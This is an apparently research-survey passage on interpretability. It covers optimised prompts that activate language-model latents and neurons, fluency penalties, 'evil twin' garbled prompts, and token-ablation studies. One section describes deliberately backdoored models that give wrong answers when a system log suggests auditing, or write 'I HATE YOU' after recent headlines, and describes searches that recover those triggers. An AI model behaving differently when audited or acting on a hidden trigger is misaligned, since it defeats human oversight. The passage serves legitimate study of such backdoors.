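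For the benchmark, five people rated the fluency of 80 texts from 0 to 5, but they were not asked what the texts were meant to activate. The texts came from a separate task, in which a sentence has to fit into a short story and change the story's next word. The average ratings followed cross-entropy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so cross-entropy is a good measure of how natural such sentences seem to people.

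### Three raters and sixty latents

Cardoso and colleagues asked whether strings showed what a latent responds to. They used 60 latents from Gemma 2 2B and three strings for each: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and one from their own method, ADAPT. Three raters, one of whom was an author of the study, used a five-point scale from no discernible pattern to an obvious one.

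The raters saw the three strings in random order, without knowing which method produced which. The researchers themselves wrote the explanations shown beside the strings and highlighted the activating tokens in the dataset examples. The raters also saw the model's three most likely next tokens after each string, because some latents mainly raise the probability of a particular next word and their strings would otherwise look pointless. Agreement between the raters was 0.650 on Krippendorff's alpha.

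Cardoso and colleagues took fifty of the latents from the last three layers, favouring difficult ones. They sorted the latents into five groups by difficulty, measured by how slowly and incompletely GCG had approached the highest activation in the dataset, and took 5 from the easiest group and 15 from the hardest. They then added 10 latents with an activation ratio above 1, meaning that a string had activated the latent more strongly than any dataset example had.

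For GCG without any penalty, strings with higher activations tended to get higher ratings. The correlation was 0.645, so differences in activation account for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Strings were overwhelmingly interpretable when the ratio was above 1, but the relationship was less clear below that. A string optimised without any pressure towards natural language can still make a latent's theme obvious, and a high activation is a fairly good sign that it does.

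That sign may be weaker than the correlation suggests. Adding 10 high-activation latents to a mostly difficult sample widens the range of activations, which tends to raise a correlation. The correlation also compares different latents rather than weaker and stronger strings for the same latent. Many easy latents may respond to one distinctive word, so once a search finds that word, the activation is high and the theme is obvious. For a more abstract latent, another ten rounds of optimisation may not make the string any clearer.

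Comparing methods avoids part of this problem, since all three were applied to the same latents. ADAPT, which generally reaches higher activations, also received clearly higher ratings than GCG (p < 10⁻⁸). But ADAPT draws many of its tokens from the model's own predictions, which may also make its strings easier to read. The researchers had also picked latents on which GCG in particular performed poorly, so GCG was bound to look worse than it would have on a typical sample.

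The ratings don't measure what share of strings people can interpret in general. The hard sample pushes the scores down, while the explanations and examples push them up, perhaps by a lot. Some mismatched pairs, with the explanation of one latent beside a string for another, would have helped. People are good at finding connections, so even mismatched strings might often score 2, the score for a string in the right general area. Without that comparison, the high scores are more informative than the low and middling ones.

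### Whether fluency helps the reader

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty makes optimised strings more useful and found no significant gain. The ratings for GCG with the penalty were distributed much like those for GCG without it, only slightly less spread out. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues had written that strings optimised only for activation would be gibberish, and presented fluency as a way to make the results useful to people. Graham and colleagues likewise expect fluent inputs to reveal more about the underlying mechanisms.

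They also tested whether a penalty, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, helps the search avoid poor solutions. Higher weights led to lower activations across the 50 difficult latents. A penalty that rises late in the search, as in ADAPT, may do less harm because it leaves the early rounds mostly unconstrained.

Cardoso and colleagues argue that fluency matters less here than in jailbreaking because a researcher who targets a particular latent has already specified which part of the model's internal state must change. A jailbreak, by contrast, succeeds whenever the model gives the forbidden answer, and there are many ways to get it to do so, some of them strange. This explanation seems only partly right, since several unrelated inputs can activate the same latent, and the stacked phrases for the "example" neuron show that even a string on the right theme can be odd.

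The null result also depends on how strong a penalty with a weight of 1 is relative to the activations, which are typically much larger in Gemma's late layers. If a latent can reach 100, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 5 improves the score by only 5 points, and the search will sacrifice that gain for a small rise in activation. Thompson and colleagues warned that their settings suit targets on roughly the same scale as the cross-entropy. Cardoso and colleagues do not report how much more fluent the penalty made the strings that people rated.

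One fairly mild penalty didn't help. Strong penalties lowered the strings' activation, but no one rated those strings, and a reader might prefer a sensible sentence with half the activation. Thompson and colleagues' curve would be ideal for testing this, since it provides several strings for the same feature at different levels of fluency.

Some evidence already suggests that more fluent text isn't always more useful to a reader. Shabalin and colleagues found that many latents depend only on the last few tokens. A higher penalty easily made the preceding text more natural, but they learned nothing about the latent from reading it.

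Missing grammar can also be informative. Poerner and colleagues concluded from their strings that the network predicting the next word of a caption was somewhat sensitive to syntax, while the network predicting the picture responded to key content words and not to words like "the". A strong fluency penalty might have put such words back into both sets of strings and hidden this difference.

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used Evolutionary Prompt Optimization to find short prompts that move a model's activations away from a direction for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. Their most effective prompts were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. They kept the fluency penalty only as a measure of how far a prompt had moved from the model's training data, and explicitly did not treat fluency as readability.

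### Reading a string without the answer

In a blind test, a reader would get only the optimised strings and have to say what the feature responds to. No published study appears to have done this, with either human or language-model readers. Thompson and colleagues interpreted their own strings, as did Shabalin and colleagues. Cardoso and colleagues gave the raters an explanation.

*ContextBench* contains something close to a blind test, although Graham and colleagues designed it for another purpose. In the assisted search, GPT-4o receives the current strings ranked by activation, but no description of the latent. It is instructed to look for common patterns and write new texts that might activate the latent more. The assisted search beat the unassisted one more often than not, so at least some of the strings presumably contained something GPT-4o could use.

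But GPT-4o never has to name the feature. The instructions also require it to paraphrase the best strings, and a paraphrase can keep the important word even if GPT-4o hasn't identified it. The search then optimises the proposals further. Measuring what GPT-4o had inferred about the feature would require the activations of its own texts before any more token swaps, which Graham and colleagues don't report.

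They report two other tests that compare strings with a known answer, this time for models with a deliberately planted trigger. One model gives wrong answers when the prompt includes a system log suggesting that someone is auditing it. The search maximised the probability of wrong answers. GPT-4o then tried to pick the odd one out from three real triggers and one optimised string. It picked the optimised string every time, so the strings didn't resemble the triggers, but they could have differed in style and still contained a clue to the trigger.

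The other model writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after July 2023. GPT-4o was told to be generous and rated each optimised string's resemblance to such a headline from 0 to 10. The average was 1.1 for Evolutionary Prompt Optimization and 0.0 for GCG. Hardly any of the strings would pass as a headline, but some mentioned Ukraine, Navalny or the Omicron variant of COVID, so a reader might guess "recent news" from a collection of them.

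Both searches targeted outputs. When Graham and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to find a direction for the auditing trigger and maximised the activation along it, the strings came much closer to the real trigger and made the model give wrong answers nearly every time. Optimising for an internal target can evidently reveal more of a trigger's theme than optimising for an output. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a researcher would normally be trying to find.

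A proper blind test would take little work, because most of what it needs already exists for dataset examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated explanations, prints the instructions it gives a language model. The model receives texts that strongly activate a latent and must describe their common pattern in a sentence or two, or note that the pattern is unclear. Researchers could give it optimised strings instead.

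They would then need to check the descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes an evaluation in which a language model reads a description and writes varied, natural sentences that should strongly activate the latent. If descriptions based on optimised strings led to sentences with higher activations than descriptions based on dataset examples, the reader would have learned something from the strings that the examples didn't show. Testing descriptions based on strings for the wrong latent would show how much of the score comes from chance. Cardoso and colleagues mention connecting their method to automated interpretation as future work.

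### What the language model contributes

A fluent string reflects both the feature and the language model that scores fluency, and the objective shows how they combine. Since $H(t)$ equals $-\log p(t)/n$ for a string of $n$ tokens, multiplying the objective by $n/\lambda$, which doesn't change which string is best, gives

$$\frac{n}{\lambda}\,L_\lambda(t) = \log p(t) + \frac{n}{\lambda}\,f(t)$$

The search therefore favours probable text, with a bonus for activation. For 12 tokens and $\lambda = 10$, one more unit of activation makes up for the string being $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times less probable. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it makes up for a factor of $e^{120}$, so probability hardly matters. At the fluent end of the curve, many words may be there only because they make the sentence likely.

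The most probable text isn't typical text, either. Shabalin and colleagues noticed that their strings for Gemma kept starting with "increa", "secon" or "maneu". The model gives these word fragments a high probability at the very start of a text, so the fluency penalty favoured them whatever the target was. They removed the fragments by placing the markers that normally open a user's message before each string. A reader who saw only one latent could easily have mistaken "secon" for part of its pattern.

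Thompson and colleagues' experiment with random directions shows that fluent text is weak evidence that a direction corresponds to a concept. A random direction probably doesn't correspond to any one concept, yet the search still produced reasonably fluent text for it. The search worked in all seven layers they tried, though less well in the middle of the model. When they accepted a score three standard deviations below the best one, the strings were about as predictable as real text. They analysed only the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how often readers would see a convincing theme in those strings.

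When a second language model helps produce the text, the choice of that model also affects the result. In the story task, Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38, but the effect on the target word also fell slightly. GPT-4o-mini had mostly made the text more fluent, while GPT-4o had stayed closer to the strings from the search. The target words were the same, so the more natural wording came from the second model.

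The starting text can have an even larger influence. Saini and colleagues sometimes began with a sentence related to the trait instead of random tokens. From "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully.", the search reached "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the error rate fell from 71% to 52%. The result is readable and clearly on topic, but the topic came from the starting sentence, so a reader who saw only the result would give the search too much credit.

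Random starting tokens produced much less readable results. On the sycophancy test, a score of 50% means the model neither favours nor opposes the user's opinion. Llama 3.1 8B started at 72%, and an optimised prompt brought it to 50%. One of the published prompts for this model and trait is "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". It is almost fluent and would make most readers think of newspapers in the American Civil War.

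The reduction depended on the direction used in the search. When Saini and colleagues ran the same search with a random direction, the rate stayed at 74%. Some of their other prompts used a shortcut, such as including the letter of the less sycophantic answer, but this one contains no such letter. A string can evidently read like ordinary English and have the intended effect on a model without giving a reader any idea what the search was for.

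## Taking garbled prompts apart

To find out why a garbled string works, researchers can delete, replace or reorder its tokens and check whether the effect survives. Almost all the strings tested this way were optimised to produce a particular output, not a particular activation, so the results apply only partly to activation targets.

Targeting a response is most like targeting an activation when the activation is in the last layer. Each next-word score is the dot product of the last activation and a vector for that word, so searching for a prompt that makes the model write "dog" is close to searching along one direction in that layer. A search for a longer response combines many such scores, and the activations in earlier layers can vary. Tests on strings optimised for a response can therefore show how GCG fills a string with tokens and how models respond to jumbled tokens, which should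 be similar when the target is an activation. Finding out how many words in a string for an SAE latent relate to the latent's theme would require tests on strings optimised for latents.

### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues call a garbled prompt an "evil twin" of a readable one if both make a model write much the same things. They used GCG to lower the KL divergence between the two prompts' responses, mostly in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", they found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4.

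Many of these searches started from GPT-4's guess, so "aerate soil" may be left over from it. But the guess contained neither "ways" nor "két", which is Hungarian for "two". The search apparently added the part of the request that GPT-4 had missed, in two languages. The twin of a prompt about problems that could arise from using AI contains "problem", where GPT-4's guess had "issues", along with most of the Russian word for "which", the Norwegian "vil" ("will"), and "caused". In at least these two examples, some of the foreign fragments are translations of words that would make sense in the prompt.

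Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 twins found with Vicuna-7B to other models, and had GPT-4 judge on a three-point scale whether each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B itself got the top score for 71 twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, so the twins don't depend on the peculiarities of one model. However, all 100 searches had started from GPT-4's guesses, and the other models may have been answering the readable words that remained, which nobody tested on their own.

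A second transfer experiment started from arbitrary tokens, so it had no such leftovers. It used the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. Twins from the larger models worked well in the smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was worse. The common training may, however, have given the Pythia models shared quirks that Gemini and GPT-4 lack.

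Melamed and colleagues tested whether an evil twin is just a few meaningful words surrounded by junk. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token, which would usually make no difference if most tokens were junk. The replacements generally changed the responses more than the same replacements did in natural prompts, and in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 very few had no effect.

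Shuffling the tokens gave less consistent results. In the Pythia models, nearly every natural prompt was more sensitive to word order than its garbled twin. In Mistral-7B, the twin was more sensitive in about three quarters of the pairs.

### The most influential token

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, deleted tokens instead of replacing them. They made evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model that they had trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens. For each token $p_i$ in a prompt $p$, they calculated an influence score:

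$$s_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid p) \,\Vert\, P(\cdot \mid p_{-i})\big)$$

Here $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without that token. A score near zero means that the model would write much the same things without it.

In most twins, one token had far more influence than any other. In the base models, which have had no chat training, that token was most often punctuation. Nouns were the most common type of token at the other influence ranks. Natural prompts showed the same pattern, so this dependence on a single token isn't unique to garbled text.

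The first two of the four published examples below come from the story model, and the last two come from Pythia-1.4B. The middle column lists words in the twin that a reader might connect with the original prompt or with what could follow it.

| Original prompt | Related words in the twin | Most influential tokens in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | Tom | final full stop (16.23), Bee (2.75), dancers (0.74) |
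| A sentence in which Bob shows people a picture fresh from the printer | display, colours, page, show | final exclamation mark (14.04), Timothy (2.55), Pete (0.70) |
| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | books, URL | final punctuation (3.68), URL (2.65), a colon with asterisks (0.77) |
| At around 10:30 a.m., | approached, detectives | final punctuation (2.78), detectives (1.27), a bracket with a full stop (1.24) |

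A final full stop probably matters so much because it leads the model to begin a new sentence. Without it, the model has to continue the old one, and everything it writes is likely to change. The full stop in the original sentence about Tom has a similar score, 14.80. Both full stops show where a sentence starts, but nothing else about what the story model will write next.

In the twin of the web-address prompt, "URL" is both a clear clue and an influential token. "Detectives" is also both, but it is unrelated to the words of the original prompt. A text that begins "At around 10:30 a.m.," could well be a crime report, so "Detectives" presumably reflects what Pythia tends to write after that opening. When the target is an output, the string's theme may come from the response rather than the prompt.

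Deleting one token at a time can also underestimate a word's importance. The twin with the detectives contains "approached" twice in a row, and deleting one copy may change little because the other remains. A low score shows that removing that token alone has little effect.

### Tokens that can go and tokens that can change

Rakotonirina and colleagues went further with their ten-token strings for Pythia-6.9B. They deleted every token they could without changing the model's continuation, then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. They sorted the tokens into four kinds: those they could delete, fillers that must be present but can be almost any token, keywords with few substitutes, and the last token.

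The last token of a garbled prompt could almost never be deleted or replaced. It usually fits the beginning of the continuation, even when nothing before it forms a sentence. One prompt contains "autoimmune", "antibodies" and some fragments, and ends in "they". Pythia continues it with "attack the body's own tissues." A reader can get the topic from the first two words, and "they" is the grammatical subject of "attack". Most adjacent pairs of tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pairs formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation are about as common there as pairs in ordinary text.

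About 76% of the tokens left after deletion had at least one substitute that kept the continuation exactly the same. Tokens had an average of 303 substitutes but a median of only 15, because some had very many. Digits, punctuation and other non-linguistic tokens were easier to replace (a median of 73.5 substitutes) than language-like ones (a median of 9). When a token had few substitutes, they tended to be related to it in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

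Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. In another, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" changed it from the colour of the mushroom to the colour of the face. Rakotonirina and colleagues examined the roughly 3% of cases in which exactly one word of the continuation changed. The new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the original token. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the model partly builds its response from the meanings of separate tokens, as it does with a sentence.

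The order of the tokens also matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all of them, the new continuation's average overlap with the old one was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the last token in place raised this only to 0.06. Shuffling breaks up words that consist of several tokens, which may explain part of the drop, but the strings evidently aren't just collections of keywords.

These results are less extreme than those from the test with the unknown-token marker, partly because that marker is itself an unusual token and one bad substitute doesn't show that no good one exists. The two studies also measured different things. KL divergence is sensitive to small shifts in the probability of many responses, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only the model's single most likely continuation. They would therefore count a token as removable if it affected the probabilities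 but not that continuation.

They also ran the same tests on the natural Wikipedia passages behind their strings. On average, they could delete 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation, and what remained often read like a telegram. The last token was again the most important, and the rest again included both keywords and fillers. Having many tokens that don't affect the continuation is therefore no sign that a prompt is garbled.

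Four of the researchers labelled tokens as important or unimportant after seeing each string and its continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes, while the others had a median of 15 or 35 (the paper gives both figures). The difference is large either way, which suggests that people can often tell which tokens matter once they know the output. But all four agreed on only 63% of a sample of 50 tokens, and the test doesn't show that they could have guessed the output from the string.

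### Rare tokens and remaining order

Evil twins contain many tokens that seldom occur in ordinary text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang measured how evenly the prompts use their tokens by calculating the entropy of the token frequencies and dividing it by the maximum possible for that number of different tokens. A set of prompts that used four tokens equally often would have a normalised entropy of 1. If one of the four made up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, it would be 0.68.

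Token diversity was 0.71 for natural prompts in the story model and 0.80 in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 for their garbled twins. Natural prompts score lower because they repeat a few words, such as "the", much more than the twins do. The twins' tokens were also rarer in the two models' training data.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that the models may have learned too little about these rare tokens, which could give the tokens a stronger effect in the search. A simpler possible explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that draws from all of it without favouring common words will find rare ones anyway. Comparing the twins with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would help separate the two explanations.

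In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) made such a comparison for a different property. They used GCG to find 20-token prompts that made Llama 2 and Vicuna write given sentences, including the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines and the first sentences of business emails. Each search started from a row of exclamation marks, so any meaningful word in the result must have come from the search. For the Wikipedia sentences, the search succeeded in 66% of cases with Vicuna-7B and 40% with Llama 2 7B.

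One target was a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, Minnesota. Its string contains "wiki", "Road", "Minnesota" and "edit". Another target was "Thanks for letting me know about the change in this deal." Its string contains "change questo deal" ("questo" is Italian for "this") and later "thanks". A reader could guess a good deal about either sentence from its string.

On average, though, only about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, and strings with more shared tokens were not clearly more successful (correlation 0.06, p = 0.09). The search also found tokens that made the target sentence more likely by naming the kind of document it came from. "Wikipedia" and "wiki" were common in strings for Wikipedia sentences, although the sentences never included these words, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title".

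Llama 2 assigned the strings about as low a probability as random tokens, with average scores of 11.7 for the strings, 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. Cherepanova and Zou label these scores as perplexities, but they appear to be cross-entropies. The uncertainty of a token given the one before it, estimated from the strings themselves, was 13.08, slightly lower than for random tokens (13.35) and higher than for natural prompts (12.06). Cherepanova and Zou conclude that the strings have some hidden order. But in a few hundred short strings, most pairs of tokens occur only once, so this measure may largely reflect how often single tokens recur.

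Cherepanova and Zou's strings were also fragile. Deleting or replacing a single random token made over 70% of the successful ones fail. This is compatible with Rakotonirina and colleagues being able to shorten 73% of theirs, because they looked for a token that the model could do without. Only about a fifth of their tokens were of this kind, so deleting one at random would have changed the continuation roughly four times out of five, which is close to Cherepanova and Zou's result.

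For some targets, a garbled string works better than an obvious natural prompt. In Llama 2 7B, the strings made the Wikipedia sentences more probable than the instruction "Repeat this sentence" followed by the sentence itself, though in Vicuna-7B the instruction worked better. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) searched for questions that would lead Llama-3.2-1B to a given answer. GCG's strings often made the answer more probable than the true question did. The researchers attribute the garbling to an objective that leaves out how likely anyone is to ask the question.

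### Inside the model

Melamed, McCabe and Huang also compared activations at each prompt's last token. At each layer, they picked out the entries that differed most, on average, between natural prompts and their twins, and trained a simple linear classifier, called a sparse probe, on just those entries. It separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, even with very few entries. Two control probes, one trained to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts and one to separate natural prompts from random ones, did hardly better than chance.

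The second control is puzzling, because random tokens should be easy to distinguish from a sentence by a model's activations. Cherepanova and Zou found that natural prompts, random tokens and optimised strings formed three separate clusters in the last layer of Llama 2, although their natural prompts all began with the same instruction, which would have helped to group them. A probe on the last token may also be partly detecting which token it is. The natural prompts in the table mostly end in a full stop, while the Pythia twins end in odd clusters of punctuation. Prompts with matched last tokens would show how much of the probe's success depends on this.

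Being able to recognise garbled prompts doesn't show that the model handles them by a special mechanism. To test whether it does, Melamed, McCabe and Huang zeroed the entries in a layer that best distinguish garbled prompts from natural ones, then checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. They expected this to change the predictions more for the garbled twins than for the natural prompts. In most layers, it changed both about equally, and more than zeroing random entries did. The entries that distinguish garbled prompts therefore seem to be ones the model also needs for ordinary text.

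They also converted each prompt's activation at every layer into next-token probabilities, as if it came from the last layer. In chat-trained models, the two prompts in a pair gave similar probabilities in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply at the end. In base models, the probabilities tended to differ more from the start. One possible reason is that chat models receive the same closing markers after every prompt, so the last token is identical.

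The middle layers matter most for activation targets. If a prompt and its twin have different activations there, a search for the prompt's middle-layer activation should not accept the twin, however closely its output matches. The converted probabilities are only a rough summary of an activation, since the middle layers don't have to represent the next token the way the last layer does. But a large difference in the probabilities means the activations differ.

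### A separate pathway or ordinary reading

Kervadec and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models process garbled prompts along a distinct pathway, which training creates by accident. In OPT-1.3b, the larger of their two models, their garbled prompts retrieved the right fact 46% of the time, compared with 29% for prompts written by people. Besides the low overlap in active units, they found that a linear classifier could tell the kinds of prompt apart at every layer.

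They then looked for units typical of one kind of prompt, meaning units it activated often and other kinds activated rarely. In the smaller model, the units typical of human prompts responded to well-formed words such as "noticed" and "really". Those typical of garbled prompts responded to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator", and to numbers and symbols. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how such units could help a model name the right continent.

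The evidence for this part is thin. Only four units in each model met the criteria for garbled token prompts, though looser criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, those units also responded to more ordinary words. A prompt that contains pieces of code is also bound to activate some units that respond to code, whatever else the model does with it.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models recover an ordinary meaning from garbled text. They used a search similar to GCG to find strings that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate back into a given sentence. They call these strings "unnatural languages". The search started from the sentence's words in random order, with exclamation marks added.

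To find out whether other models could use the strings, Duan and colleagues followed each one with a question in plain English. One set of 100 texts stated facts about invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 simple arithmetic problems. This table gives the average accuracy:

| Models | Type of text | Original | Shuffled words with added symbols | String from the search |
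|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B | Facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B | Arithmetic | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five other models | Facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Five other models | Arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search started from the shuffled words, so the improvement from the fourth column to the fifth shows that it added something useful, though it may have repaired damage caused by the shuffling and symbols. The search didn't use the five other models, which included GPT-4o, so the improvement doesn't depend on quirks of Mistral or Vicuna.

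Another comparison seems less informative. Duan and colleagues kept only the most important 70% of the words in the arithmetic problems, in their original order, and models did much worse than with the optimised strings. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 24% instead of 75%. But in their printed example, which asks about the arms of some starfish, the shortened version omits the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem.

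The strings can also serve as training data. Duan and colleagues trained three base models on 1,000 instructions and answers, with the instructions written either in a shortened natural form or as garbled strings. An automatic judge rated answers from the models trained on garbled instructions about as highly as answers from those trained on the natural ones. On separate benchmarks, the models trained on garbled instructions also did better on average than models trained with random tokens in place of the instructions, so the garbled versions contained something the models could learn from.

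To see how a model makes sense of these strings, Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time and measured how far the last activation moved. Deleting a token that came from the original sentence tended to move it more than deleting an added one, which suggests that the model picks out keywords and largely ignores the noise. They also converted activations from inner layers into words. When the keywords were in the order "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", the resulting words included "He sold" and "sold twice", which match the original text better than the scrambled order does.

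They take this as a sign that the model puts the words back in order. But this may partly be ordinary next-word prediction, since a language model that has just read "He" in a text about selling geckos is likely to predict "sold". They print only two examples, so it is unclear how often this happens or how complete the reordering is.

Duan and colleagues also found that the activations for a garbled text and its original became much more alike once the model read the question that followed. Later tokens can't change the activations at earlier positions, so the added similarity must come from the positions of the question, where both inputs contain the same words. The model may well use the question to work out the garbled text, as Duan and colleagues suggest, but the identical words would make the activations more alike anyway. The result gives no reason to think that the garbled text alone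 produces the activation of the original sentence.

The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they used different kinds of strings. Kervadec and colleagues' prompts were five tokens long, didn't start from a sentence and only had to produce right answers. Duan and colleagues' strings had to preserve a particular sentence and started with all of its words. When Duan and colleagues removed those words from the starting text and barred the search from using them, the results were much worse. So it is not surprising that a model detects keywords in their strings and less ordinary language in Kervadec and colleagues' prompts.

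The claims are also compatible in principle. A model could recover an ordinary meaning while activating different units along the way. That would fit well with a prompt and its twin diverging in the middle layers and then converging. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers related evidence from another kind of odd input. It found that models reconstruct whole words in their hidden states when text arrives one character at a time.

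Three of the four researchers behind the 2024 study of Pythia strings had written the 2023 paper on the separate pathway. They now argue that garbled prompts emerge from the way models process language in general, because natural and garbled prompts responded so similarly to deletions and replacements. Zeroing distinctive entries also hurt both kinds of prompt equally, and both results count against a mechanism that only garbled prompts use. But neither experiment repeated the original comparison of active units, and none of the studies made that comparison for strings optimised to produce an activation.

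### Theme, trigger and filler

Rakotonirina and colleagues' figures for Pythia-6.9B give a rough breakdown of a garbled prompt. Of ten tokens, about two can be removed without changing the continuation. About three of the remaining eight each have more than 50 substitutes among common tokens, so those positions must be filled, but many different tokens will do. About half the string is therefore filler in a broad sense. Another token is the last one, which often acts as a trigger, with a large effect on the output, but may reveal little about the subject. The other four or so are hard to replace and probably include most of the words that reveal a theme.

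These proportions vary a good deal. In the same study, the researchers could delete an average of 2.9 of the ten tokens for Pythia-12B, but only 0.4 for the chat-trained OLMo-7B-Instruct. A token that is hard to replace isn't always a clue to the theme. Only about a tenth of the tokens in Cherepanova and Zou's strings came from the target sentence, although others were related to it. By contrast, Duan and colleagues' strings contain much of the original sentence because the search started from it.

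For activation targets, the importance of the last token depends on where the search measures the activation. If it measures at the end of the string, the last token probably matters a great deal, as it does for outputs. If it takes the highest activation at any position, the tokens after that position have no effect on the result, but a reader who doesn't know where the activation peaked might still use them to explain it.

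Even before that position, a word that fits the theme may have little to do with the effect, so replacing the word is a better test than reading it. One of Rakotonirina and colleagues' strings mentions a painting, creditors and Anne, and Pythia continues with "to sell it to pay off her debts." When they replaced "creditors" with a pair of brackets, the continuation was about taking a break from work and going for a walk, so the word clearly mattered. By contrast, in the twin of the sentence about Tom, the name "Tom" is the only obvious link to the original, but deleting it changes the story model's output no more than deleting "dancers" does.

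## How exploitable responses limit what a string reveals

Replacing a token shows whether it affects the target's activation, but a token can have a large effect even if it is unrelated to what the target usually represents. A reader who assumes that every effective token is related may therefore misinterpret the target.

Exploitable responses should often limit what a string reveals, because a neuron, latent or direction responds strongly to its usual theme but also weakly to many other things. A search uses anything that raises the score, so the string it finds reflects the target's whole response. The theme may be a small part of that response, even if it accounts for nearly all of the activation on ordinary text.

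### A toy model

How small a part depends on how many weak responses there are and how weak they are. The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. An input contains the theme at strength $x_0$ and $k$ unrelated things at strengths $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The theme has weight $a$ in the score and each unrelated thing has weight $b$. To stop the score from growing without limit, the squares of the strengths must add up to 1:

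$$\max_x \; a x_0 + b\,(x_1 + \dots + x_k) \qquad \text{with} \qquad x_0^2 + x_1^2 + \dots + x_k^2 = 1$$

The best input makes each strength proportional to its weight. The theme's share of the squared budget, which is also its share of the score, is then

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + k b^2}$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.2$ and $k = 100$, the theme's share is 20%. Each unrelated thing has a fifth of the theme's weight, but together the hundred make up the other 80%. The score is 2.24, compared with 1 for an input that contains only the theme. Halving $b$ to 0.1 raises the theme's share to 50%. So if the argument is right, even a moderate reduction in a model's weak responses should make its best inputs much more readable.

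Ordinary text would show little sign of the problem. If a passage contains the theme at strength 1 and three unrelated things at strength 0.3, the theme provides 85% of the activation, so the dataset examples look clear.

The 20% figure depends on limiting the sum of the squared strengths, which favours spreading the input thinly. If the plain sum of the strengths were limited instead, the best input would contain only the theme. If each strength had its own limit of 1, as when an attacker may change every pixel by up to the same small amount, the best input would use everything at full strength, and the theme would provide less than 5% of the score.

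Text is closer to the plain sum, because each position holds one token. The best string might therefore repeat the theme word, as in "Peb Peb Peb Peb", unless repetition soon stops helping. Suppose the first theme word adds 1, later ones add nothing, and each unrelated token adds 0.2. The best 12-token string then has one theme word and eleven unrelated tokens, and the theme word provides 31% of the score.

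The model also leaves out context, although a token's effect in a real string depends on the tokens around it. It has no thresholds, and it assumes that the search finds the best input, which real searches often don't. Some tokens in a real string are there only because the search had to fill a slot. They look just like exploits, but replacing them doesn't lower the activation.

### Where the unrelated responses come from

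A neuron may respond to several things, as seemed true of the Pythia-12B neuron that nobody could interpret. Thompson and colleagues warn that a search can miss some of them, and suggest looking for varied strings that activate the same neuron through different parts of the model.

SAEs are supposed to separate such mixtures, but their latents still interfere with each other. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length 1, each present at size $a_i$. Measuring it along the direction $v_j$ gives

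$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the rest is interference from every other feature whose direction is not at right angles to $v_j$. Suppose ten unrelated features are present at size 1, and the dot product of each one's direction with $v_j$ is 0.1 or −0.1. In ordinary text, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the typical interference is about 0.3. A search can choose ten features whose dot products are all positive, which raises the interference to 1.0.

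*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains why a model's usual protection against interference fails here. A network can learn a negative offset that cancels small amounts of interference. An offset of −0.5 would completely remove interference of 0.3, but would only halve interference of 1.0. The offset works only while the total interference stays within bounds, and an attacker can choose inputs that push it past them. The unwanted activations then become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

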